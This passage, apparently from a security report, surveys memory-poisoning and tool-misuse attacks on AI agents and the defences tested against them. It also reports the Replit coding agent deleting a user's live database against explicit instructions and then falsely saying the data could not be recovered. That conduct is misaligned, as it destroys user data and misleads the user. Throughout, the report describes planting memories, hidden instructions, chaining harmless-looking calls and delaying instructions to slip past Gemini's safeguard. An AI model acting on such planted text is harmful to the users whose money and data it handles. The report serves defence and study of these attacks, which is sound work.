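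Combining the six scanners, so that a tool counted as hostile if any of them flagged it, caught many more of the hostile tools. When the published rates are averaged over the 13 behaviours, this combination missed about 26% of the purpose-built tools and 8% of the altered ones, but it also flagged about 66% of the harmless software projects. Hu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 81.4%, which is lower than the 86% a scanner would have scored by flagging everything, because 86% of their samples were hostile.

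These tests measure how easy hostile tools are to make and how hard they are to detect. They don't measure how often people install these tools or how often agents then select them, so they don't provide an end-to-end attack success rate.

### A memory that changes the choice of tool

An attacker can also change which tool an agent chooses when none of the tools is malicious. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemMorph* by poisoning the agent's memory. They set tasks in which the safer tool was the right choice but a riskier one was also available. For example, if a server malfunctions, the agent can inspect its logs or shut it down immediately. Both calls are legitimate, and shutting down the server would sometimes be correct.

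Each planted record makes the risky tool seem reasonable without instructing the agent to call it. One states a technical fact, one reports an earlier incident, and one sets out a general policy. In the joinery firm's case, the agent might have to choose between emailing a supplier to confirm new bank details and paying straight away. The notes could contain a figure on how rarely such checks find anything, an account of a late fee after one such check, and a rule about paying promptly.

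The agent's memory held 300 harmless records, plus three poisoned ones for each scenario. The tests covered ten models and three benchmarks, with three scenarios per benchmark and 200 tasks per scenario. The agent chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The average over the ten models was 78.1% on MetaTool, 74.8% on ToolBench and 59.2% on τ²-bench. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate on two of the three benchmarks.

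The main results compare MemMorph with other attacks but not with a clean memory, so agents might have made some of the risky choices without any attack. Low rates under weaker attacks suggest that such choices were few in at least some settings. On ToolBench, Claude Opus 4.1 chose the risky tool in 84.7% of tasks under MemMorph but only 8.1% under ToolCommander, an attack that works through tool descriptions.

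Zhang et al. attribute much of the effect to the mixture of a fact, an incident and a policy, which resembles independent evidence for one conclusion. When they used three records of a single kind, the success rate in one test fell from 78.6% to 59.4%. But the agent also retrieved those records less often, in 81.5% of tasks instead of 93.8%. If the retrieved records had been as persuasive as before, the success rate would have been about 68%. On that rough estimate, the loss of agreement between different kinds of record explains about half of the drop, and less frequent retrieval explains the rest.

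Like others in the earlier sections, the attack weakened as the memory filled up. With 2,000 harmless records in memory, it succeeded 43.1% of the time. Planting the malicious records through ordinary conversation, instead of writing them directly into the store, lowered the success rate by 9.9 percentage points on average. The attacker must know the agent's tools and have a copy of the instructions its memory system uses to process new records, which is realistic for open-source software but less so for a closed product. The tests also covered only a single choice of tool, which a later step or a human might correct in real work.

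### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Some misuse is not visible in any single tool call. For example, the assistant is allowed to search the mailbox and send email, so it can find the firm's salary list and send it to the firm's accountant as part of a normal job. Sending the list to a stranger takes the same two kinds of call, but it is harmful because the second call sends private data returned by the first outside the firm.

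A check that considers each tool call separately will approve both calls in a pair if each is allowed on its own. With five tools there are 25 ordered pairs of calls and 125 sequences of three, and a firm that grants permission tool by tool has permitted all of these combinations without reviewing them.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many steps, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The attacker is a group of language models that plans an attack, monitors what the agent does and rewrites its text when progress stalls.

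In an attack that Jiang and colleagues call tool chaining, a hostile user splits a forbidden task into calls that each look harmless and requests them one at a time. This succeeded in 73.3% to 96.3% of cases across six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant, but tool chaining still worked on it far more often than trying to talk it into the whole task, which succeeded in 27.2% of cases. The researchers suggest that its safety training helps it detect a harmful goal but not the separate pieces of one. At the joinery firm, only someone who can type requests to the assistant could attempt this, such as a dishonest employee or a thief with the bookkeeper's password.

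An outside attacker has to influence the agent through the content it reads. In one version of this attack, called task injection, the planted text leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through a plausible intermediate step. For example, the user might want an event added to a calendar, while the attacker wants an email sent. The text first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, after which sending an email no longer seems out of place.

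Content that an agent reads can also shift its goal gradually. A shopping agent told to buy cheaply might read a series of product pages that stress a particular brand and end up paying more for that brand. This kind of manipulation succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Qwen-3 and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Whether newer models resist better

Jiang and colleagues also tried the generic message from the first AgentDojo tests, which stays the same however the agent behaves. Comparing it with task injection shows how much a fixed attack can understate the danger. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of both attacks and of AgentLAB's memory poisoning and tool chaining.

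| Model | Fixed message | Adaptive task injection | Memory poisoning | Tool chaining by a hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 48.0 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 63.3 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 51.3 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 | 67.3 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 73.3 |

The fixed message's success rate fell from 62.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 2.1% on the newer GPT-5.1, about a thirtyfold reduction. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 79.9% to 21.5%, less than a fourfold reduction. Newer models are better at rejecting injected instructions, but testing them with a familiar attack overstates the improvement.

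A model's age alone doesn't predict its resistance. Gemini 3 Flash is much newer than GPT-4o, yet the adaptive attack worked on it in 43.1% of cases. The attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this test, but a stronger attacker might have succeeded, since the model that wrote the attack texts, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, was small by 2026 standards.

Even fixed attacks through the same route can succeed at very different rates against what appears to be the same model. Text in tool outputs hijacked Gemini 3 Flash in 41.0% of AgentLAB's cases but only 8.8% of those that Sakib and colleagues ran. The tasks and wording differed, so neither figure measures the model's general vulnerability. Sakib and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about newer models, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 29.4 percentage points more often through a tool's description than through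 its output.

AgentLAB's summary figures should also be read with care, because its overall rate for GPT-5.1 is 69.9%, while the model's rates for the five attack types average 60.2%. For the other five models, the overall rates match the averages. Both benchmark studies date from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

Progress against poisoned memory was much smaller. The attack success rate fell from 63.3% on GPT-4o to 51.3% on GPT-5.1, and it was 38.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which no injected task had hijacked. One likely reason is that a planted memory doesn't have to contain a command that the model could reject. The columns aren't strictly comparable, however, because the false notes in AgentLAB's memory cases make a request the agent would normally refuse look acceptable, whereas the planted text in task injection has to introduce a task nobody requested.

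## What has been found in deployed products

The success rates so far come from simulated offices, shops and inboxes, or from researchers' own copies of an agent. For products in everyday use, there are only individual cases, and the strength of the evidence varies. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, and hostile content in circulation shows that somebody is trying it, but proving harm requires tracing a loss back to a poisoned memory.

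### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users at the start of that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The feature was on by default. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already examined how outsiders could reach it through connected apps, uploaded documents and web pages that ChatGPT browsed, as he describes on his blog Embrace The Red. He reported the problem to OpenAI, which closed his report because it considered this a "safety" issue, not a security one, according to TechSpot.

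Rehberger then built a complete attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. Hostile content led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, the app sent everything the user typed and every reply to the attacker's server, including in new conversations. If the bookkeeper's assistant had this weakness, one malicious web page could expose every later conversation about suppliers until somebody deleted the memory.

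OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, but the fix only stopped data from leaving the app. Futurism quotes Rehberger's warning that a website or document "can still invoke the memory tool to store arbitrary memories". A false account number stored in memory can cause harm even if no data leaves the app.

In autumn 2024 Rehberger tried to change what Gemini had saved about him by giving it a document to read, as he describes in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He used Gemini Advanced, the paid subscription that then included memory. Gemini generally doesn't call certain sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this by hiding an instruction in the document that takes effect only when the user does something they were likely to do next anyway. By then Gemini is answering the user and no longer processing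 the document, so the safeguard doesn't apply. MPBench's conditional commands and the calendar invitation that Nassi and colleagues later sent to Gemini work the same way.

Rehberger had already used this delay in an email attack that leaked private data through an image link. Techzine reports that Google responded by limiting the links Gemini could display and took no further steps against the delayed instructions. Both companies therefore blocked a route for sending out stolen data, but hostile text could still reach their assistants. Gemini users can inspect their saved memories on a settings page. Rehberger's demonstrations don't show how often the two attacks succeed or whether anyone else has used them.

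### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a business platform for running agents, in *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on October 9, 2025. The team built a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read web pages, and switched on its memory. When a session ends, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

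The attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link, in this case to a page about national parks with invisible text at the bottom. The assistant described the parks as asked and mentioned nothing odd, because the hidden text was aimed at the model that summarizes the conversation. The text imitated the markers that separate the conversation from that model's instructions, so the model followed the hidden text as if it were part of them. It then wrote the attacker's instruction into the summary under an invented heading.

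Days later, the user returned to book a flight. The assistant booked it and also sent the booking details to the attacker by putting them into a web address and opening it with its page-reading tool. The user saw only an ordinary confirmation.

Bedrock's default summarising prompt may have helped the attacker, since it instructs the model never to forget any detail of the conversation. Unit 42 used that prompt unchanged but left off Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filter against prompt attacks. Amazon told the team that such attacks are easy to prevent by turning the filter on. Unit 42 agrees that the filter, together with a default check on user input, can stop the specific attack it built, and it doesn't regard the problem as a flaw in Bedrock.

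Unit 42 reports no success rate and no run with Guardrails on, and Amazon gives no figures to support its claim of effective protection. It is also unknown how many Amazon customers run agents with memory on and the filter off.

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an August 2026 demonstration of an attack that did not need to send any data out. Forcepoint, another security company, hid a sentence naming a fake booking provider on a page of travel advice. A test assistant with a browser tool stored this as a useful fact and later recommended the provider. Because this was a test assistant, the result is better evidence about the method than about any product on sale.

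### Claude Code's own notes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its notes in files on the user's computer. The version that Cisco examined loaded the first 200 lines of those files directly into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's own rules.

Cisco's attack started when a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project that contained a hostile package. Claude Code offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, lets a package run its own code during installation. The hostile package's code overwrote Claude Code's notes for every project on the computer and changed a setting so that the attacker's text was also added to each new prompt. If the user had turned the memory off, the code turned it back on.

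The attacker wrote directly to the memory store and did not need the model to save anything. Torres and colleagues set this approach aside as impractical against a personal assistant because it requires a break-in. That objection is weaker for a coding agent, whose work includes installing strangers' packages and whose memory is a set of ordinary files that any program running as the user can edit.

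The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted notes that presented bad security habits as project requirements. When asked where to keep an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another), Claude Code recommended writing it into the project's shared source code, gave no warning, and offered to create the files.

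Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the machine, and by extension any script running as that user, and that it expects users to vet the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, since code with that much access could steal the user's files anyway. But removing a malicious package doesn't undo its changes to the memories, so a user who removes it could still get the attacker's advice.

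Cisco says the change "significantly reduces" the risk but doesn't report how often the updated agent follows a poisoned note. The Cisco researchers call the attack MemoryTrap, according to OWASP's article on memory as an attack surface. In an April 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned memory can spread between users and from agent to agent. That is a reasonable worry about shared memory, but Cisco's published experiment shows the attack spreading only across projects and sessions on one computer and doesn't test spread between users or agents.

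### Companies that plant their own praise

Microsoft (2026) published evidence on February 10 that people outside research laboratories are trying to write to AI assistants' memories. Its security team spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to store promotional text in those memories. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

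The prompts were hidden behind links and buttons, typically labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source, or as the first choice in its field. Some companies included whole paragraphs of advertising. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools such as the CiteMET package let any website add such a button.

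This is an explicit command to remember something, the simplest of the write channels, but unusually, the text appears in the box where the user types. The assistant therefore receives it as the user's own request, and a safeguard that separates the user's instructions from outside content could easily treat it as trusted. If the bookkeeper clicked such a button on an invoicing company's blog, her assistant would have no obvious sign that she didn't want the company remembered.

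Microsoft doesn't report that any real user received a changed answer. The only stored memory it shows is for a website it invented, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. It says the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others and that their effect changed over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own product, Copilot.

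The figure of 50 also counts distinct prompts, not victims. One prompt might sit behind a single button that nobody clicked or behind thousands that people clicked every day. The write, retrieval and use rates are missing.

Microsoft's count probably also misses a good deal. It covers links in email, but the buttons are mostly on websites. Microsoft advises companies to look for such links by searching for words like "remember" and "trusted", and it notes that every prompt it found contained such wording. If Microsoft used the same search, it could only have found prompts with that wording. Such a search would miss a plain false statement with no request to remember it, like MPBench's policy-conformant facts.

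### Criminals and instruction files

Thieves have tried something close to memory poisoning. In May 2026 the security company Socket found a campaign it named TrapDoor, which used more than 34 malicious packages on npm and similar registries for Python and Rust (The Hacker News, 2026). The earliest activity dates from May 22. The packages posed as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers and stole passwords, access keys and crypto wallets.

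Several of the npm packages also planted hidden instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, files that coding agents read for a project's standing instructions. An agent that followed them would run a "security scan" that would find and steal the developer's secrets. The attackers also proposed adding such files to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. Any developer who later opened one of these projects with a coding agent might then have been exposed. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether maintainers would accept the files.

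Whether this is memory poisoning depends on the definition. Developers normally write instruction files themselves, so the attackers were not corrupting anything the agent had learned. But the effect is much the same, because the text remains after the session ends and the agent loads it as instructions in the next one. The method also closely resembles the one in Cisco's demonstration, in which installing a package changes the agent's files.

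The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted the files or that any agent ran the false scan. Even a confirmed theft would not prove that an agent had run it, because the packages also contained ordinary malware that took the same secrets without an agent's help. TrapDoor is good evidence that criminals consider agents' instruction files worth attacking, but not that such attacks succeed.

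### Damage without an attacker

The clearest case of actual damage involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be recovered, though it could be, by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

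This was tool misuse because the agent used its valid access to do something its user had explicitly forbidden. It was not memory poisoning, because nobody had planted false content for the agent to rely on. The agent was also not a confused deputy, because no outsider was using its authority. The agent made its mistake at the first of the four decisions behind a tool call, which is whether to act at all.

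The difference matters when a firm decides what to protect. Keeping the agent away from live data would have saved Lemkin's database, which even the most careful check on what enters memory would not have done. The same limit would also reduce what an attacker could do with a poisoned memory. If the invoice assistant can pay only accounts the owner has approved, it matters little whether a bad transfer begins with a stranger's email or the model's own mistake.

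### How common the attacks are

In the November 3 IT Pro feature *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) reports the view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. The 31 companies Microsoft identified contradict this only if businesses that use the technique to advertise themselves count as attackers. The view fits the known cases of theft and sabotage, since the closest example, TrapDoor, attacked instruction files rather than memory.

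Known cases may be a poor guide, however, because delayed effects are hard to trace. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told O'Flaherty that an agent may act on a planted fact weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with". *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article in Homeland Security News Wire by one of the study's researchers, describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Attacks that waited for a trigger and attacks that gradually shifted the agent's behaviour passed checks that examined one step at a time. MemGhost was built to keep the agent from mentioning the false memory, so its victim would have nothing to report.

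A victim might also misread what happened. If the joinery firm paid a stranger, the owner would probably suspect a forged invoice, a familiar fraud, and might never open the assistant's notes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 2% of victims trace their loss to a memory entry and make it public. With 20 victims, the chance of no public case is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance falls to about 13% with 100 victims and practically zero with 1,000. On these assumptions, the lack of a public case is compatible with dozens of thefts but hardly with thousands. If fewer than 2% of victims traced and publicized their losses, more thefts could have occurred without a public case.

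The true number is probably still small. Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks and would gain from publicising a real theft, yet in the reports described here Microsoft found only advertising and the other two published only demonstrations. Criminals also have quicker methods. Code that can rewrite an agent's notes can usually copy the user's passwords too, as TrapDoor's packages did, and a thief with the passwords doesn't need to wait for the agent to act on the altered notes. Memory poisoning makes more sense for someone who can only send an email or publish a web page, and that kind of attack is also the hardest to trace.

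## Protecting the memory: filters, source labels and checks on writing

An email with a stranger's bank details has to get through several stages before it costs the joinery firm money. A filter could remove it before the model reads it. The agent could leave the account number out of memory, or save it with a warning. The retrieval function could leave the note out on the following Friday, and a final check could stop the assistant from acting on it. Researchers have tested defences at each stage, mostly one at a time.

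### Filters that look for commands

Prompt-injection filters scan incoming text before the agent uses it. To test whether they also protect memory, Dash and colleagues ran four of them on MPBench's attacks and some harmless texts. They tested each filter as released, then retrained or adapted three for memory poisoning. The table shows the percentage of attacks each filter caught and the percentage of harmless texts it wrongly flagged.

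| Filter | All attacks | Strong-signal attacks | Weak-signal attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33 | 51.67 | 18.34 | 0.33 |
| DataFilter | 23.00 | 28.86 | 10.74 | 53.33 |
| CommandSans | 52.33 | 68.33 | 28.34 | 45.00 |
| PromptArmor | 67.67 | 84.44 | 42.50 | 1.00 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67 | 48.33 | 46.66 | 5.33 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00 | 72.78 | 43.33 | 8.67 |
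| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60 | 74.45 | 42.34 | 2.67 |

PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to judge each text, did best. If the joinery firm received 500 harmless emails a month, PromptArmor would wrongly flag about five and DataFilter about 267. But PromptArmor's overall rate of 67.67% depends on the mix of attacks, and is consistent with a test set that has three strong-signal attacks for every two weak-signal ones. An attacker can choose to send only weak-signal attacks, so PromptArmor's 42.50% rate on those is more relevant to the firm.

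Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement. That is fair for the overall rates, though PIGuard became much better at catching weak-signal attacks. It also caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks and raised 16 times as many false alarms.

Plausible false claims are hard to filter partly because a filter that receives only the text has to treat identical texts alike. If a fraudulent notice of new bank details differs from a genuine one only in the digits, a filter that blocks 90% of the fraudulent notices will also block about 90% of the genuine ones. Retraining can't change this, because the text doesn't show who owns the account.

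PromptArmor caught 42.50% of MPBench's weak-signal attacks while flagging only 1% of harmless texts, so those attacks were not that well disguised. In one example, a document describes entering a password at an unfamiliar web address as standard procedure, and the address is a clue. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap between types of attack when they ran PromptArmor on their own attack emails, with a ChatGPT model as the judge. It caught 85% of the emails containing orders but only 6% of those containing false claims or polite requests. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

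### Instructions not to save

Another approach leaves the hostile text in place and tells the model not to remember it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions. The simplest adds a rule to the system prompt against forming memories from instructions in outside content. In the second, an automatic method called GEPA tests that rule against attacks and revises its wording. The third, called spotlighting, puts markers around outside content and tells the model not to save anything between them. The fourth combines the simple rule with the markers.

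The researchers first used their original attack. They then produced an adapted attack by rerunning the search for attack wording with access to the defended prompt's format. The table gives write rates, in per cent, for the 500 cases that aimed to change what the assistant says.

| Model | No defence | Optimised rule, original attack | Optimised rule, adapted attack | Rule and markers, original attack | Rule and markers, adapted attack |
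|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 16.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

The optimised rule appeared almost completely effective against the original attack, but the adapted attack raised the write rate on Kimi from 6.2% to 64.6%. On the 200 cases about agent actions, it rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8% where its table has 25.2%, but the rise is large either way.

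No single prompt suited every model. Adding markers kept Kimi's write rate at about 3% under both attacks but left DeepSeek's above 50%. If the joinery firm switched models, it would have to test its defence again.

Sonnet and Gemini saved nothing in any of the 500 cases with the optimised rule, even under the adapted attack. Five hundred failures would be unlikely if these attacks had a true success rate above about 0.6%. That bound applies only to the attacks tested, and the search did not always find a stronger attack. For example, against GPT-5.4 with the simple rule, the adapted attack planted fewer agent actions than the original (56.0% compared with 83.5%).

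Under both versions of the rule, the models could still save memories when a user asked directly. But an invoice assistant also has to learn from documents. Spotlighting forbids saving anything from marked text, so the bookkeeper would have to enter a new supplier's real details herself.

Pulipaka and colleagues also had a language model scan each document first to find and remove the planted hostile passage. The best scanner, built on the open model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage.

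Their other detector was a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The probes exceeded 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents.

Using such a probe requires access to the model's activations, which a firm renting a closed model doesn't have. A probe trained on one model performed no better than chance on another after a simple alignment of their activations. It reached 0.74 to 0.85 when the alignment instead rotated one set of activations to fit the other.

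These scores may overstate the protection because the study's attack documents relied on reusable wording, which a detector could learn to recognise. A detector might miss a covering letter that only states a false account number, since it contains no such wording.

### A label for each entry

Dash and colleagues argue that defences should operate where the agent writes to memory. Among other defences, they propose recording each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from. An entry in the invoice assistant's store might then look like this.

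| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | The timber merchant has a new bank account, ending 4471 |
| Origin | Attachment to an outside email, received 6 March |
| Written by | Automatic summary at the end of the 6 March session |
| Derived from | The attachment and the bookkeeper's request that day |
| Trust | Low |
| Status | In quarantine; nobody has confirmed it |
| Expires | 3 April, unless someone confirms it |

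The program around the model has to fill in the origin, because the model can't reliably identify which part of its context a statement came from. The program fetched the attachment, so it can record the source correctly. If the model wrote the label, a sentence in the attachment might cause it to name the bookkeeper as the source.

Summaries are the hard part. When the model condenses an email and a request from the bookkeeper into one note, the program can't see which words came from which. A cautious rule gives the summary the lowest trust of anything that went into it:

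trust(summary) = min(trust(source 1), trust(source 2), …)

If the bookkeeper has a trust score of 1.0 and an outside email has a score of 0.2, a note based on both gets 0.2, and so does any later note that draws on it. This prevents a false claim from gaining trust each time the agent rewrites it.

The rule also gives low trust to sound entries. The assistant reads outside email in every session, so before long nearly all its notes would have a trust of 0.2, and the labels would no longer help tell sound notes from suspect ones. The program could limit this by having the model summarise each source separately, but it would then lose notes that depend on combining sources, such as a record that an invoice matched the bookkeeper's order.

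*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes SENTINEL, a defence that uses labels of this kind. It borrows taint tracking, an older computer security technique that marks untrusted input and whatever a program derives from it. SENTINEL also checks for entries whose structure resembles forged reasoning.

### Quarantine, confirmation, expiry and rollback

Labels protect the firm only if the program acts on them. One option is quarantine, which keeps a doubtful entry but prevents the agent from using it. *Truth-Maintained Memory Agent* proposes a "Flagged Bin" for contested content beside the ordinary memory. Unlike deletion, quarantine keeps a genuine change of bank details available for someone to check. But someone has to review the quarantined entries, or the agent will never use the genuine ones.

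Asking the bookkeeper to confirm an entry can show whether she wants it saved, but she may not know whether it is true. A request that shows only the new account number makes it easy for her to approve the change without checking it. A better request would also show the old number and where the new one came from, and ask her to call the merchant on the phone number already in the accounts.

An expiry date limits how long a false entry can do damage. In the invented example from the first section, 30% of attempts put a false number into memory, and each stored entry had a 20% chance per session of redirecting a payment. If entries expired after four Fridays, the chance that an attempt ever succeeded would be 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^4), or about 18%, instead of approaching 30%. Copies must keep the original expiry date, or each new summary would restart the expiry period. True entries expire too, so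 the bookkeeper would have to reconfirm them periodically.

Rollback restores the store to an earlier snapshot. It requires knowing roughly when the poisoning happened, and it discards everything the assistant has learned since the snapshot. If the firm discovered the false number after five weeks, it would also lose five weeks of sound notes. If the program records what each entry was derived from, it can instead delete only the false entry and the entries derived from it. Even this may leave some damage, as it did in Shang and colleagues' experiment with harmful skills.

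According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a comparison that includes the company's own product, OWASP's Agent Memory Guard implements some of these controls. It screens both reading and writing and offers quarantine, snapshots and rollback. It also keeps cryptographic fingerprints of stored content, which reveal later changes. The fingerprints would help against malware that edits an agent's files directly, as in Cisco's demonstration, but not when the agent saves the false entry itself, because the fingerprint would then match the false version.

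At retrieval, the program can multiply each entry's similarity score by its trust. In the five-note store described earlier, the false note that the merchant's invoices never need a signature scored 0.91. With a trust of 0.5, its score drops to about 0.46, and the real rule, at 0.79, replaces it as one of the two retrieved notes. This works because the store contains a trusted note on the same subject. If the false note were the only one about the merchant's bank account, it might still rank first.

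### Scoring a memory before saving it

Torres and colleagues combined several of these ideas in AM-Sentry, which has three saving policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen at retrieval. The loosest policy asks a language model whether the information might be useful later. The middle one asks the model to score each candidate from 0 to 1 on four points, then applies two formulas:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

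vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the candidate if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The type value is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin value is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

With these values, the program can easily save a false account number from a stranger's email. If the model classes the account number as contact information, its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Even from an unknown source it would be only 0.1, so the vulnerability test can never reject an entry classed this way. If the model also rates the account number as essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 however little the model trusts it, and the program saves it. This helps explain why the middle policy still let through 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini-2.5-Flash.

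Under the strictest policy, the model scores each candidate memory on seven criteria. The program rejects a candidate if its safety score is below 0.6, a score meant for content that could change how the agent behaves. Otherwise, the program combines the other six scores, which include source trust and contradiction with existing memories, and rejects the candidate if the total is below 0.4. A second model then checks for signs that hostile text manipulated the first.

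Without a defence, about 98% of these attacks reached memory. The strictest policy reduced this to an average of 15% with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only to 77% with Llama-3.1-8B, which applied the checklist poorly. The retrieval screen checks each retrieved note for relevance, embedded instructions, contradictions and untrustworthy claims. With both the policy and the screen in place, the average share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour was below 12% on the first three models and 20% on Llama.

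To measure how much the defence reduced performance, the researchers gave the agents a simulated working week and tested what they remembered and which tools they called. For A-Mem, the agent they report in most detail, answer accuracy usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the stricter settings, and tool accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell more with Llama because it blocked many legitimate memories.

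That drawback is minor for an office assistant that mostly remembers meetings and deadlines. The joinery firm, however, could lose entries it needs. A genuine change of bank details also alters how the agent behaves, so the checklist might well reject it. Torres and colleagues also say that they chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence. The second limitation is serious, given Kimi's results with the optimised rule.

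### Comparing memories with one another

AM-Sentry mainly judges the candidate memory itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A-MemGuard* that many poisoned records look harmless in isolation, and cite an earlier benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned records. Their defence compares the conclusions that different memories lead to.

When a query arrives, the system retrieves several related memories and has the model reason about the query from each one separately. It reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations and scores how much that chain differs from the others. It then discards any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.

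Suppose the assistant checks whether a £6,200 invoice needs a signature and retrieves five notes. Four record the owner signing the same merchant's large invoices, and the fifth is the false note that no signature is needed. The reasoning chains based on the first four notes include the owner's signature, while the fifth goes straight to payment, so the system discards the fifth note. It also saves the faulty chain in a separate store of "lessons", which is meant to keep one mistake from becoming a precedent for the next. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with those lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

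Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95%, and by over 97% on an agent that handles patient records. It cut the success of indirect attacks that build on their own earlier results by over 60%. Agents using A-MemGuard were also more accurate on harmless tasks than agents using any other defence in the comparison.

The method assumes that most memories are benign, but the few entries retrieved can be mostly malicious even when the store as a whole is not. AgentPoison's few planted examples often filled every retrieval slot, which would leave no clean record for comparison. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack, FARMA, that adds enough consistent forged entries to form a majority, and reports that A-MemGuard fails against it.

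Torres and colleagues object that A-MemGuard doesn't suit memories made up of facts, since a bare account number involves no reasoning to compare. The system could also make a mistake if the merchant really does change banks, because four old notes would agree on the closed account. It could then discard the correct new note and save it as a lesson in what not to do.

### A second memory for safety

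A defense can check what the agent is about to do instead of what it remembers. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps a separate record of safety-relevant information while the agent works. Before each tool call, a small model updates this record from the latest step. The same model, prompted as a judge, then uses the record to approve or block the call.

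The shadow memory at step t is m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1}), where M is the memory manager and s_{t−1} is the previous step. The judge receives the proposed action and m_t but not the full history. In one test, the memory manager recorded that a document was confidential, then that a contact worked outside the company. The judge allowed both searches and blocked the email that would have sent the document to that contact.

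When hostile users split a forbidden task into harmless-looking calls, ShadowMem reduced their success rate from 100% to 8.3%. The agent still completed 17 of 18 harmless tasks (94.4%), though one more failure would have lowered that figure by more than five points. Training was essential because the untrained system blocked everything, which stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing any harmless tasks. When attackers knew the design and wrote text to mislead both the manager and the judge, 12.5% of attacks succeeded.

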